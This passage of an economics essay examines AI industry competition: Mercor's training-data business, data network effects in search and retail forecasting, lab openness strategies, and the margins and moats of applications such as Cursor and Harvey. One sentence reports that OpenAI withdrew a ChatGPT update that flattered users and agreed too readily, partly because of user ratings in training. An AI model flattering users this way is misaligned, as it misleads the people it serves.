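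Access to working businesses looks like the most durable of these advantages. A dataset ages, but an operating company produces new decisions and results every day, so a supplier with a long-term agreement can keep replacing its data. By contrast, the code of a closed startup is a one-time purchase. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business programs for agents to practice on. Mercor also builds tests for companies based on their own work. The owners of the original programs can compete too, because a company like Salesforce knows its own software better than anyone who copies it. Labs have already partnered with companies such as Shopify and Stripe.

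Selling to both labs and ordinary businesses could bring back the neutrality problem. Foody writes that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". That would probably appeal to a lab, but a bank might worry that a supplier it lets study its work will help the labs automate that work for its competitors. Sacra expects banks, consultancies and law firms to refuse to share records of their work with labs directly, and sees Mercor's access to their former employees as a way around this. Those employees can describe how they worked but generally can't hand over their old employers' files.

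For now, margins are thinner than at most technology companies. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and it paid about two-thirds of that to contractors, leaving about $200 million for employees, software and computing. Its gross margin has improved from about 27% in 2025, and it has told investors to expect 46% next year and 56% in 2030, when it projects revenue of nearly $69 billion.

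Mercor could reach 56% by selling the same data several times, charging for software, or using AI for more of the work. Foody says the company already spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Paying contractors less would also help, but only where many people can do the job. Contractors told Forbes that in 2025 Mercor ended a $21-an-hour project involving Meta's short videos and invited some of them to another at $16 an hour. Mercor disputes the report. Lawyers who can get $400 an hour have much more bargaining power.

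The courts could also raise the cost of contractors. In a class action filed in California in October 2025, workers argue that Mercor should have treated them as employees. If employee status added 10% to what Mercor pays them, and Mercor couldn't raise its prices, its gross margin would fall back to about 27%.

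## Products that improve from their customers' data

Mercor pays lawyers to show a model what good work looks like. Some companies get that kind of information free from customers using their product. If this creates a data network effect, a rival can't attract customers without data that it needs customers to produce. Search engines are the standard example, and in the best measurements, the effect is real but too small to explain Google's lead.

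### From a click to a better product

Suppose someone searches for a train timetable, skips the first two results and clicks the third. The search engine records the query and the click. Its training software uses the click as evidence that the third result was more useful than the first two, and moves that result up the page. Later users find the timetable faster, so some come back more often and their searches produce more clicks, though any of these steps can fail.

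| Link | What can break it |
|---|---|
| A user acts | The user gets an answer without clicking or rating anything |
| The company records the action | A contract or privacy rule forbids it to keep or use the data |
| Software turns the record into a training signal | The action doesn't show what the user thought |
| The product improves | The company retrains slowly, or the data teaches it nothing new |
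| More users come | They don't notice the improvement, or never try the product |

Google has made its click data less informative by showing AI-written answers above its results. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop users in which these answers raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Click records don't show whether a user who read the answer and left was satisfied or gave up.

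Clicks are a noisy signal. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged Google's results and changed what people clicked, so a click partly reflects where Google placed the result. Ratings can mislead too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal and thought this had contributed to the problem.

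Speed matters because data ages. Google Maps can use a driver's speed within minutes, whereas a lab may need months to train and test a new model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a company's stock of useful data, D, with the equation

dD/dt = ηQ − μD.

If usage is constant, a company's stock of useful data settles at ηQ/μ, where Q is usage, η is the amount of useful data the company gets from each unit of usage, and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. If μ is 0.5 a year, the company ends up with the equivalent of two years of data, however long it has been in business. If a rival reaches the same usage, the gap between their stocks halves about every 1.4 years.

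The same paper derives a threshold for the strength of the loop, above which one company takes the whole market. Below it, several can coexist. To see why in a simplified version, suppose 100 extra users improve the product enough to attract another 100g users, who attract another 100g², and so on. The total is 100/(1 − g). If g is 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain. If g is 0.01, it adds about one user. If g reaches 1, the leader's gain keeps growing at least until the market or the usefulness of the data runs out.

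### Hagiu and Wright's model

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes between learning across users and learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, since data on each driver's speed improves the traffic forecast for all drivers. Google's Nest thermostat learns within one user, since knowing when one household likes the heating on doesn't improve the thermostat for other households.

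In the model, an incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) compete on price in every period. Customers value firm i's product at

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ),

where sᵢ is its value without any data, and the learning curve fᵢ gives the value added by data from Nᵢ past periods of sales. All customers have the same tastes, so one firm wins all of them. Either firm can sell below cost today to get data that will make its product more valuable later. The entrant wins if its product's advantage without data, s_E − s_I, is at least

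Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

δ is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. Each firm's part of the sum is calculated as if that firm wins every customer from now on. Δ is therefore an average of the incumbent's present and future leads in learning, weighted toward the near future.

An entrant with less data can win if its product has more left to gain from data. Suppose the two products would be equally good without data. Data adds $10 a year to the value of the incumbent's product, which can't improve any further. It adds nothing to the entrant's product this year, but would add $12 a year from next year if the entrant won the customers now. With δ = 0.9, Δ is 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, so the entrant wins. It has to sell at $10 below cost for a year, but can then charge $2 above cost every year, and those later profits are worth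 $18 today. With δ = 0.8, they are worth only $8, less than the $10 loss, so the incumbent keeps the market.

If both products had to be free, customers would choose the one that is better today, and the incumbent would win in either case. An entrant can get around this by paying people to use its product, as Microsoft does by rewarding users of its search engine, Bing.

The advantage a firm gets from data also depends on the shape of its learning curve. Many products need a minimum amount of data before they improve at all, then improve quickly, then level off. Before two competing firms reach their minimums, the one with less data left to collect is ahead, so an entrant that needs little data can be ahead of an incumbent that has collected more. If the firms have identical curves, a discovery that brings both closer to the minimum helps the one with more data, because its advantage arrives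 sooner. Once both are improving, a discovery that brings them closer to the point where improvement levels off helps the one that is behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its lead.

When a product uses a customer's data to improve only for that customer, the incumbent is as likely to win as when the data improves the product for everyone, but it earns less profit. A thermostat that learns this way becomes harder to replace the longer a customer uses it. Customers who expect this switching cost demand a lower price at the start.

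Learning from customers' data differs from an ordinary network effect. A messaging service becomes useless if everyone leaves, but a traffic forecast still benefits from the data of drivers who have left. People choosing a messaging service also have to guess what everyone else will choose. Customers don't have to guess when a product learns only across users, because they can use the better product today and switch tomorrow.

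Customers' guesses about what others will choose matter again if the product improves while customers are using it, if they pay once for years of use, or if it learns both from all its customers and about each one, as a search engine does. Suppose two free products start with no data. Learning from everybody would add $8 to either product's value, learning about one customer would add $3, and each kind of learning takes one period. If customers expect everyone to choose the incumbent, the entrant's product has to be better by δ times the smaller amount, or $2.70 with δ = 0.9. A customer who was the only one to choose the entrant would miss the improvements from everybody's data, and one who tried it and came back would have delayed the incumbent's personal learning. The incumbent has no data advantage in this example and wins because customers expect everyone to choose it.

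### When there is little left to learn

A lead in users is worth most while both products still have a lot to learn. Suppose a product's quality depends on its number of users, N, as

quality = 100 × (1 − e^(−N/100,000)).

| Leader's users | Rival's users | Leader's quality | Rival's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| 300,000 | 100,000 | 95 | 63 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
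| 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The leader has about three times as many users as the rival in every row. With exactly three times as many, its lead in quality would peak at 38 points, when the rival had about 55,000 users. After that, the rival gains on the leader in quality, even though the gap in users keeps growing. The rival needs 300,000 users to reach a quality of 95, no matter how many the leader has.

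A small gap in quality can still decide a sale when customers need very few errors, as with the document checkers. If quality is a success rate, the rival's product in the third row fails once in 20 attempts and the leader's about once in 22,000. The leader can also regain its advantage when customers want something new, because both products start near the bottom of another curve and the leader has more users to learn from.

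### What Bing learned from clicks

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured how much data improves a search engine and how much users care about the improvement in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). To measure the improvement, they followed 43,991 search terms for a year after the terms first appeared in Bing's records. They counted only the changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result, because people who look up a news story early may click more than people who look it up later, even if the results haven't changed.

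Each doubling of past searches for a term raised the share of users who clicked the top result by roughly half a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise this share on Bing from 23.5% to 24.8%. They compare their estimates with two earlier studies:

| Study | Increase in past searches for a term | Measured gain in clicks | Allcott and colleagues' prediction |
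|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (2017) | 300 to 1,900 | About 2 points | 1.5 points |
| Schaefer and Sapi (2023) | 1 to 5,000 | 3–5 points | 6.1 points |

In the study, search results kept improving as data grew, whereas the curve in the invented example has a ceiling. A search engine with ten times as much data as a rival keeps a small lead of about the same size as both grow. More data remains useful because many searches are rare. On Bing, 38.7% of searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year.

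For the second part, the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For some of those who accepted, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people rated the results less relevant, but when they could choose freely again, Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. So people noticed a large change in quality, and most didn't act on it. The improvement Bing would get from Google's data is probably much harder to notice.

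Trying Bing made more difference. When the researchers simply asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterward. Google's position therefore depends partly on users never learning whether they like the alternative, which is close to the role expectations play in Hagiu and Wright's model.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated the American desktop market, where Google handles 88.9% of searches made on Google or Bing. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left that share unchanged after rounding. If users paid attention, knew how good both products were and could switch without effort, Google's share would fall to about 76%. The data loop increased the effects of such changes by only about 1%, equivalent to a g of roughly 0.01 in the simplified example, which is too weak to protect any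 company.

The simulations of the loop are the most speculative part of the study. They extrapolate from new search terms to established ones and leave out any benefit of scale in indexing web pages. But even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that the experiment allowed, sharing data mattered much less than getting people to try Bing. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five authors had worked at its research division, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

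Sharing data can also raise prices at first. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to sell below cost to collect its own, so customers lose that discount until the data arrives. If the entrant's product is already strong, customers can lose more from the higher prices than they later gain from the shared data.

### Amazon's forecasts

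*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) used Amazon's sales data to test whether the company's enormous range of products helps it predict demand, as it would if data on one product improved forecasts for others. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, with diminishing returns, but adding more products to a category usually made no difference.

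Theory had suggested that more products and longer sales histories would both improve forecasts. According to Bajari and colleagues (2019, journal version), forecast errors should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the length of the sales history. Halving the part of the error that depends on history therefore takes four times as much history, so a company with one year of sales would need four years to halve it and sixteen to halve it again.

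A smaller shop can't match Amazon's range of products, but data from more products hardly improved Amazon's forecasts. The shop can build a long sales history for each product it sells, although a history of only a few sales a week would be less informative. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data. The researchers attribute this to new models and better technology, and a competitor could hire people to make similar improvements.

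### What is known about AI models

Labs don't publish how much they gain from usage data, so the evidence for AI models is indirect. Frequent changes of leader suggest that usage data has done little so far to keep leading models ahead. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. On OpenRouter, a model typically led for only a few months. The ten most popular models in late 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

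OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so leaders probably last longer elsewhere. The turnover is also little evidence of what a lab could learn if it could use all its customers' data, because much of the business data is off limits. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that businesses send through its API unless they agree. Anthropic and Google make similar promises to paying business customers. Labs have more freedom with consumer data. In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train on their conversations, which it keeps for up to five years if they agree.

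A bank's use of a model may bring the lab a lot of revenue without improving its next model. The lab can still learn from complaints and from how much customers use each feature. A developer that builds the bank's application on the lab's model may have permission to learn more, and some companies that make coding tools already train models on their own usage data.

Companies also use models from several labs. Knowles (2026), in *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*, reports that 69% of companies in data from the software-monitoring firm Datadog were running three or more models. A survey cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* found that 81% of chief information officers were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% a year earlier.

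These figures overstate how evenly companies divide their work. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms gave over 90% of their usage to one model. This concentration limits how much a rival's product improves when it shares customers with the leader. In the earlier example, a leader with 300,000 users has a quality of 95 and a rival with 100,000 has 63. Suppose half the leader's customers also start using the rival. The rival's quality rises to 92 if they give it as much data as its existing customers do, but only to 68 if they give it a tenth as much.

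Companies add model providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that 11% of business teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from their existing provider. Yet in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, 36% of the largest companies said they might replace one of their main AI platforms within a year, though replacing a platform is harder than planning to.

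Sources disagree even about which company currently leads. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* puts OpenAI's share of business spending on models at 27% in 2025, down from 50% in 2023, and Anthropic's at 40%. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56%. The first set of figures comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, while Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic gained share in both, which is hard to explain if learning from customer data gave OpenAI enough of an advantage to protect its early lead.

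### Openness and who gains from the loop

An application developer learns from its customers too, and some of what it learns applies only to the model it uses. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how the lab that supplies the model can profit from this. In their analysis, the lab chooses a fee and a level of openness, meaning how much it reveals to help others adapt its model. The application developer adapts the model, and its staff gain experience as people use the product. A rival lab then offers another model at a low fee.

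Openness makes the lab's model cheaper to adapt, so people use the application more. But published tools and technical details also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt. If the two labs charge the same fee in the second period, the application developer stays with the first lab when

kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

Q₁ is usage in the first period, k is how much each unit of usage reduces the cost of adapting the same lab's model again, and η₁ is the first lab's openness. The lab has three strategies. In "Harvest", it charges a high fee, is fully open and accepts that the customer will leave. In "Defend", it keeps the high fee but reveals less so that the customer stays. In "Dominate", it charges a low fee to encourage usage, which creates enough experience to keep the customer even if the lab reveals more.

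Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one set of example values, which give these total profits for the lab:

| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 (the maximum) |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

As experience becomes more valuable, the lab first becomes much less open and then more open again. The lab may therefore release an open model either because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them.

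A rule that forced labs to be fully open could backfire. With k at 0.25, the lab could no longer keep the customer, so it would switch from Dominate to Harvest and raise its fee. Usage in the first period would fall by 39%, from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model would be easier to adapt. Usage in the second period would be 9% higher than without the rule, at 14.1 instead of 12.9, because the rival's model would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain.

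Here the application developer learns from using the lab's model, but the model itself doesn't improve. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, this is learning within one user, so it creates a switching cost and not a network effect. It helps the lab only if the developer's experience is hard to transfer to another model. A software company that stores its test cases and examples in a form that works with any model keeps much of that experience when it switches, and the openness trap can then disappear.

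The size of k in real businesses is an open question. Xu and colleagues suggest giving new tasks, with the same quality target, to teams that have used a lab's model for different lengths of time. If the experienced teams saved as much work with a rival's model as with the familiar one, their experience would give them no reason to stay with the lab.

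## What application developers can defend

An AI application usually looks like the easiest product in the industry to copy, because developers rent models that labs will rent to almost anyone. A rival can have the same basic abilities on the same day. Casetext, a legal research company, got early access to GPT-4 in 2022 and was selling an assistant that used it by March 2023.

Coding agents have made development faster still. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its staff had built Cowork, an assistant for office workers, in about ten days, and that Claude had written nearly all the code. (Snowflake's CoWork is a separate product.)

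Cowork also shows how a supplier can start competing with its customers. A few weeks after the launch, Anthropic added a plug-in for legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, each fell by more than 10% in a day. Investors were guessing, since law firms hadn't had time to switch. In *The New Moats* (2017, updated in 2023), the venture investor Jerry Chen gives the earlier example of Jasper, which sold marketing text written by OpenAI's models and then had to compete with OpenAI.

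### A $20 subscription

An application developer pays for a model every time someone uses its product. Cursor's individual plan starts at $20 a month, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding tools. Suppose the developer of a similar assistant charges $20 a month, pays a lab 6 cents per request, and spends $2 per subscriber on hosting and payment fees.

| User | Share of subscribers | Requests a month | Model cost | Gross profit |
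|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 50 | $3 | $15 |
| Average | 40% | 200 | $12 | $6 |
| Heavy | 10% | 1,500 | $90 | −$72 |

The company makes an average gross profit of $2.70 a month per subscriber, a margin of 13.5%. Heavy users are a tenth of subscribers and make 59% of the requests. If they rose above about 13% of subscribers, the company would lose money on the average subscriber. If 5% of subscribers leave each month, the average one stays for 20 months and brings in $54 of gross profit, which doesn't pay for much advertising.

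A blogger who writes as evisdev did a similar calculation for Cursor at older prices. A subscriber who used all 500 requests, at 4 cents each, cost Cursor the whole $20 fee, but the average subscriber used much less and left a margin of 60–80%. Like a gym membership, the plan relied on most subscribers using less than their full allowance. Agents make this harder to sustain because one instruction can now set off a long series of model calls. Newcomer reported that Cursor's biggest losses came from a group of individual programmers who ran up huge bills with Anthropic.

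The margin depends mostly on what the company pays for models and how it uses them:

| Change to the example | Model cost per subscriber | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15.30 | 13.5% |
| Model prices halve | $7.65 | 52% |
| 70% of requests go to a model that costs a fifth as much | $6.73 | 56% |
| Both of these | $3.37 | 73% |
| Model prices rise by half | $22.95 | −25% |
| Each request uses twice as many tokens | $30.60 | −63% |

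Sending easy requests to a cheaper model, known as routing, raises the margin slightly more than halving the price of every model. For instance, a cheap model can rename a variable, and an expensive one can look for a bug that spans many files. If the software misjudges which requests are easy, and the expensive model has to redo a fifth of the requests sent to the cheap one, the margin is 46% instead of 56%.

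The company could also charge for heavy use. If it included 300 requests and charged 8 cents for each one after that, a heavy user would pay another $96 a month and become profitable. The overall margin would be 42%, as long as the heavy users stayed and didn't change their usage. Newcomer's sources said Cursor's business contracts, which combine a per-person fee with a usage charge, had far better margins than its individual plans.

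A lab that sells its own application has a cost advantage that routing can't remove. An estimate for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 put its gross margin on model use at 70%. At that margin, a request that costs an outside developer 6 cents costs the lab less than 2 cents. The lab could serve the subscribers in the example for $6.59 each, including the other costs, and earn a 67% margin at the same $20 price.

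Labs have used this room to offer generous subscriptions. The Decoder reports that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may consume up to $5,000 of computing. If that figure is based on the prices Anthropic charges outside developers, Anthropic's own cost at a 70% margin would be $1,500. It would still lose $1,300 a month on such a customer, though presumably few use that much. A competitor that charged the same $200 but bought the tokens from Anthropic would lose $4,800.

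### Cursor and its suppliers

Anysphere built Cursor by adding AI models from several labs to Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Anthropic, an important supplier of those models, became a direct competitor when it began selling Claude Code in 2025.

Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion by spring 2026, but its gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January, according to The Information. The true margin may have been even lower, since The Information lists Cursor among startups that count part of their computing costs as marketing.

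In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, a commentator who writes as ethanding blames Anthropic for Cursor's losses. By this account, Anthropic tried to drive out resellers by pricing Claude Code so low that programmers paid about a fifth of what Cursor paid per token. Cursor had earlier made a small gross profit, and its losses began when its suppliers cut the prices of their own products. Some of this comes from unnamed sources.

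The squeeze is easy to believe because it follows from the lab's cost advantage. Anthropic's motive is harder to establish, since a lab that only wanted more subscribers might have chosen the same prices. Ethanding also predicted that Claude Code would become more expensive once Cursor was no longer a threat. Anthropic cut some model prices over the next few months, but those cuts may not have applied to Claude Code subscriptions.

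Cursor responded by training its own model, Composer, which it released in late 2025. The Decoder reports that a team of about 20 researchers built it from open-source models. By April 2026 Cursor was making a slight gross profit, which The Next Web (2026) attributes to Composer and to cheaper outside models. Sacra reports that large business customers were profitable by then but individual programmers still weren't.

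According to ethanding, Composer was cheaper than the leading models but worse at hard problems, so Cursor still needed Anthropic and OpenAI. To close the gap, it needed far more computing power. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Cursor said a shortage of computing power had limited the size of its models. In April, Cursor began training on the accelerators of SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, in February. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor, and the purchase closed on 14 August.

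SpaceX paid $60 billion in its own shares for Cursor, about 3% of SpaceX's stock and 23 times Cursor's annualized revenue from businesses. Cursor had enough money to continue on its own, at least for a while, though Ethanding takes the sale as proof that even the most successful application couldn't survive independently. In January Cursor held $2.7 billion in cash against liabilities of $550 million, and before the sale it had been arranging to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. SpaceX offered more than the other investors, along with the computing Cursor lacked. SpaceX also gained information about how programmers work, and it said in its prospectus that coding produces quick feedback that is useful for training models.

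Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). It proposed 12 November as the final day and withheld its next model, Astra. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it said that Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers that choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider stops supplying them.

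*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Cursor's users could still access OpenAI's models by connecting a personal OpenAI account and paying for them directly, although some of Cursor's features work only with models that Cursor supplies. Cursor also had Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division and released in July, and Grok 4.6 followed in August. It had become less dependent on outside labs, but it could no longer offer every leading model, which had been one of its main attractions. Scale AI similarly lost its neutrality when Meta bought a stake in it.

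Cursor's current profitability isn't public. Amplifying cites a Forbes estimate of about $4 billion in annualized revenue in June, and Nordqvist gives $2.6 billion for business customers alone, so businesses probably account for around two-thirds of revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At the June rate, Cursor would have contributed only about $500 million of that $5 billion increase in the weeks after the takeover. Much of the rest probably came from renting computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic.

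### What a rival can't rent

Chen divides business software into systems of record, which hold information such as a company's customer list, and systems of engagement, which people use to work with that information. Companies replace systems of engagement more often. Cursor is a system of engagement because a programmer who closes it still has all the code and can open it in Claude Code. Habits, shared settings and long contracts with large companies give Cursor some protection, but much less than Snowflake gets from eight years of a bank's reports.

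Distribution can matter more than the product. Slack was the leading office chat application when Microsoft launched a competitor, Teams, in 2017 and included it with Office. Teams had more daily users than Slack within about two years, and Salesforce bought Slack in 2021. An AI startup with a good idea faces the same danger from any company that already sells to the startup's customers.

Applications are harder to remove when they are connected to a customer's other systems, but the company that supplies those systems may have the stronger position. Abridge's software drafts medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Many hospitals use it inside Epic, the record system in roughly two-fifths of American hospitals. Epic promoted Abridge as a partner in 2023, then announced in August 2025 that it would offer its own note-writing tool, using Microsoft's technology. Chen had warned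 that an application relying on a single data source is hard to defend against the company that controls that source. Abridge still has a head start and happy customers, but hospitals that want to drop it have an alternative already connected to their records.

The need for regulatory approval keeps out hobby projects, but it protects the first company less than one might expect. In February 2018 the FDA, the American medical regulator, allowed Viz.ai to sell software that alerts specialists to likely strokes on brain scans. Viz.ai had to go through a special review because its product was the first of its kind. Later companies could use a quicker route by showing that their software was substantially equivalent to something already on the market. Six months after Viz.ai's approval, Aidoc got clearance for software that flags bleeding in the brain. Approval can also make it harder to adopt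 a better model, because a significant change may need another review unless the FDA has agreed to that type of change in advance. Abridge and competing note-writing tools mostly avoid this process because a doctor checks and signs each note.

Records of how people do their work may give developers a longer-lasting advantage. Cai argues in the talk summarized by AI Engineer that a builder's moat is a continuing connection to real work, together with the software to retrain on it whenever a better model comes out. Suppose an application developer has 2,000 past insurance claims, with experts' decisions and a way to grade new answers. When a lab releases a new model, the developer can test it on those claims in a day, repeat the fine-tuning, and offer customers the improved version soon afterward. A newcomer with the same model wouldn't know where it fails. Cai has a stake in this argument,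 because he ended the talk by announcing a business that would help companies do this.

### Harvey and the law firms

Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, shows which of these protections work in a profession with a lot of specialized data. Its annualized revenue passed $100 million in August 2025, three years after its founding, and investors valued it at $8 billion that December.

Harvey doesn't own the most important legal data. Since June 2025, an agreement with LexisNexis has given Harvey's users access to American case law and to a service that checks whether a judgment is still valid. LexisNexis also sells an AI assistant, so Harvey depends on a competitor for its law library, as it does for its models. Thomson Reuters, the other big legal publisher, bought Casetext for $650 million in 2023 and combined its assistant with Westlaw.

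Harvey can accumulate each law firm's preferred clauses, its instructions for reviewing a type of contract, and its rules about which lawyers may see which client's documents. The firm owns all of this, but would have to set it up again with another supplier. Suppose a firm with 500 lawyers has built 150 automated procedures in Harvey, and rebuilding each one would take three days of a lawyer's time, worth $2,000 a day. Rebuilding them all would cost $900,000, and giving every lawyer a day's training on the new product would cost another $1 million.

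These switching costs protect Harvey fairly well against a cheaper product but poorly against a better one. If a rival charged $600 less per lawyer each year, the firm would save $300,000 a year and need more than six years to recover the cost of switching, so it probably wouldn't bother. But if the rival's product saved each lawyer one more hour a month, worth $250, the firm would gain $1.5 million a year and recover the cost in about 15 months.

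Harvey therefore has to keep up with the best models, and it can do so by paying for access to them. In May 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google, even though OpenAI's startup fund had been one of its first investors. A law firm that stays with Harvey gets the better models without rebuilding anything.

It is too early to know how loyal Harvey's customers are. The London firm Allen & Overy, one of the first large customers, gave Harvey to about 3,500 lawyers in February 2023. Most firms that use it signed up later, so many have faced few renewals. Those renewals came while legal AI budgets were growing and firms could try a second product without canceling the first.

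### Do infrastructure pioneers always lose?

The venture firm DVC argues that applications end up with most of the value in every computing wave. Cai makes an unusually strong version of this argument. He told his audience that no pioneer of an infrastructure technology had held more than 10% of its market in the long run. He supports this only with analogies to railroads, Amazon's cloud and Google.

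The railroad analogy is poor history. Cai says that American railroads charged tyrannical rents and "got nationalized as soon as the automobile moved in". The federal government took control of them in December 1917 to move troops and supplies during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in 1920.

Amazon began renting out servers in 2006. In 2024 its cloud business had revenue of $107.6 billion and about 30% of the market for cloud infrastructure. Cai might mean the whole cloud market, including applications. Amazon's share of that would be around 18%, based on the research firm Gartner's estimate of about $596 billion in worldwide spending on public cloud services in 2024. Applications made up about $250 billion of that spending, less than half.

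Amazon also earned more from the cloud than the companies that sell applications on it. Its cloud division had an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024. Salesforce, one of the largest companies to sell mainly cloud applications, made $7.2 billion in its financial year to January 2025. Cai is right that Amazon never became a major seller of business applications. But Google and Microsoft own both big clouds and some of the world's most popular applications, so one company can succeed in both layers.

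The profit IBM lost in personal computers went largely to Intel and Microsoft, which also supplied infrastructure, so this example fits Cai's claim less well than it first seems to. IBM set the standard with its PC in 1981, but it had only about 5% of the market by the time it agreed to sell the business to Lenovo in 2004. It had bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers were free to sell to others, so Compaq and many other companies could make compatible machines.

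Microsoft took over much of the application layer. Lotus 1-2-3 had been the leading spreadsheet in the 1980s, but when customers moved to Windows after 1990, Microsoft had a good version of Excel ready and Lotus was late with its Windows version. Excel had passed 1-2-3 by the time IBM bought Lotus in 1995. Application developers who compete with model labs have reason to worry about this precedent, though customers can change AI models much more easily than they could replace Windows.

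Old infrastructure can also keep earning money long after something better arrives. Chen notes that revenue from servers with Intel-type processors didn't pass that of mainframes and other large machines until 2009. Application leaders haven't been especially safe during these changes either. Salesforce displaced Siebel in customer records, and Workday displaced PeopleSoft in personnel records. The advantage has gone to whichever company had something its customers couldn't easily replace, which in the PC business was the operating system. There is no general rule in this history that profit moves from infrastructure to applications.

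### Compared with chips and clouds

| | Application | Accelerator | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to copy | Weeks for the basic product, years for some customers' approvals and connections | Usually 2.5–4.5 years | Months with a powered site, years without one |
| Capital needed | A few million dollars to start, much more to train large models | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one chip, billions for a full platform | $50–60 billion for a one-gigawatt site |
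| Main suppliers to choose from | Several labs and many open-weight models | One leading chip manufacturer and three makers of HBM | Mostly Nvidia, with AMD, Google and Amazon as alternatives |
| Effect of a better model | Makes the product more useful, or unnecessary | Usually more demand, though the model may suit a rival's chip | Usually more demand |

Application developers are clearly at a disadvantage in time and capital, but they have more freedom to choose suppliers. Nvidia would need years to move its newest chips from TSMC to another manufacturer, whereas Cursor offered OpenAI's GPT-5 on the day of its release. Being able to choose among models limits how much one lab can charge developers, but the lab still has lower costs when it sells directly to the same customers.

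An application developer also carries less risk if demand falls, because it doesn't need debt like CoreWeave's or purchase commitments like Nvidia's. If a developer pays by the token and its customers do a third less work, its model bill falls by a third. Cursor gave up some of that flexibility when it began training its own models.

Cheaper computing helps application developers and hurts the companies that rent out chips. In the $20 example, halving model prices raises the gross margin from 13.5% to 52%. The developer won't necessarily keep the gain, because rivals get the same price cut. If competition pushed the margin back to 13.5%, the savings would go to customers, who would pay about $11 for the subscription. Harvey would have a better chance of keeping some of the savings, since a law firm won't spend $1.9 million to switch for a small discount.

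Better models create the most uncertainty for application developers. Suppose a lab's model completes 60% of tasks correctly on its own, and an application raises that to 75% by giving it the right documents and checking its answers. If the next model completes 90% and the application raises that to 93%, the application's contribution shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3. Customers who were paying only for fewer mistakes may go directly to the lab. A hospital might still pay for the application if it can write results into pat
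records and the lab's product can't.
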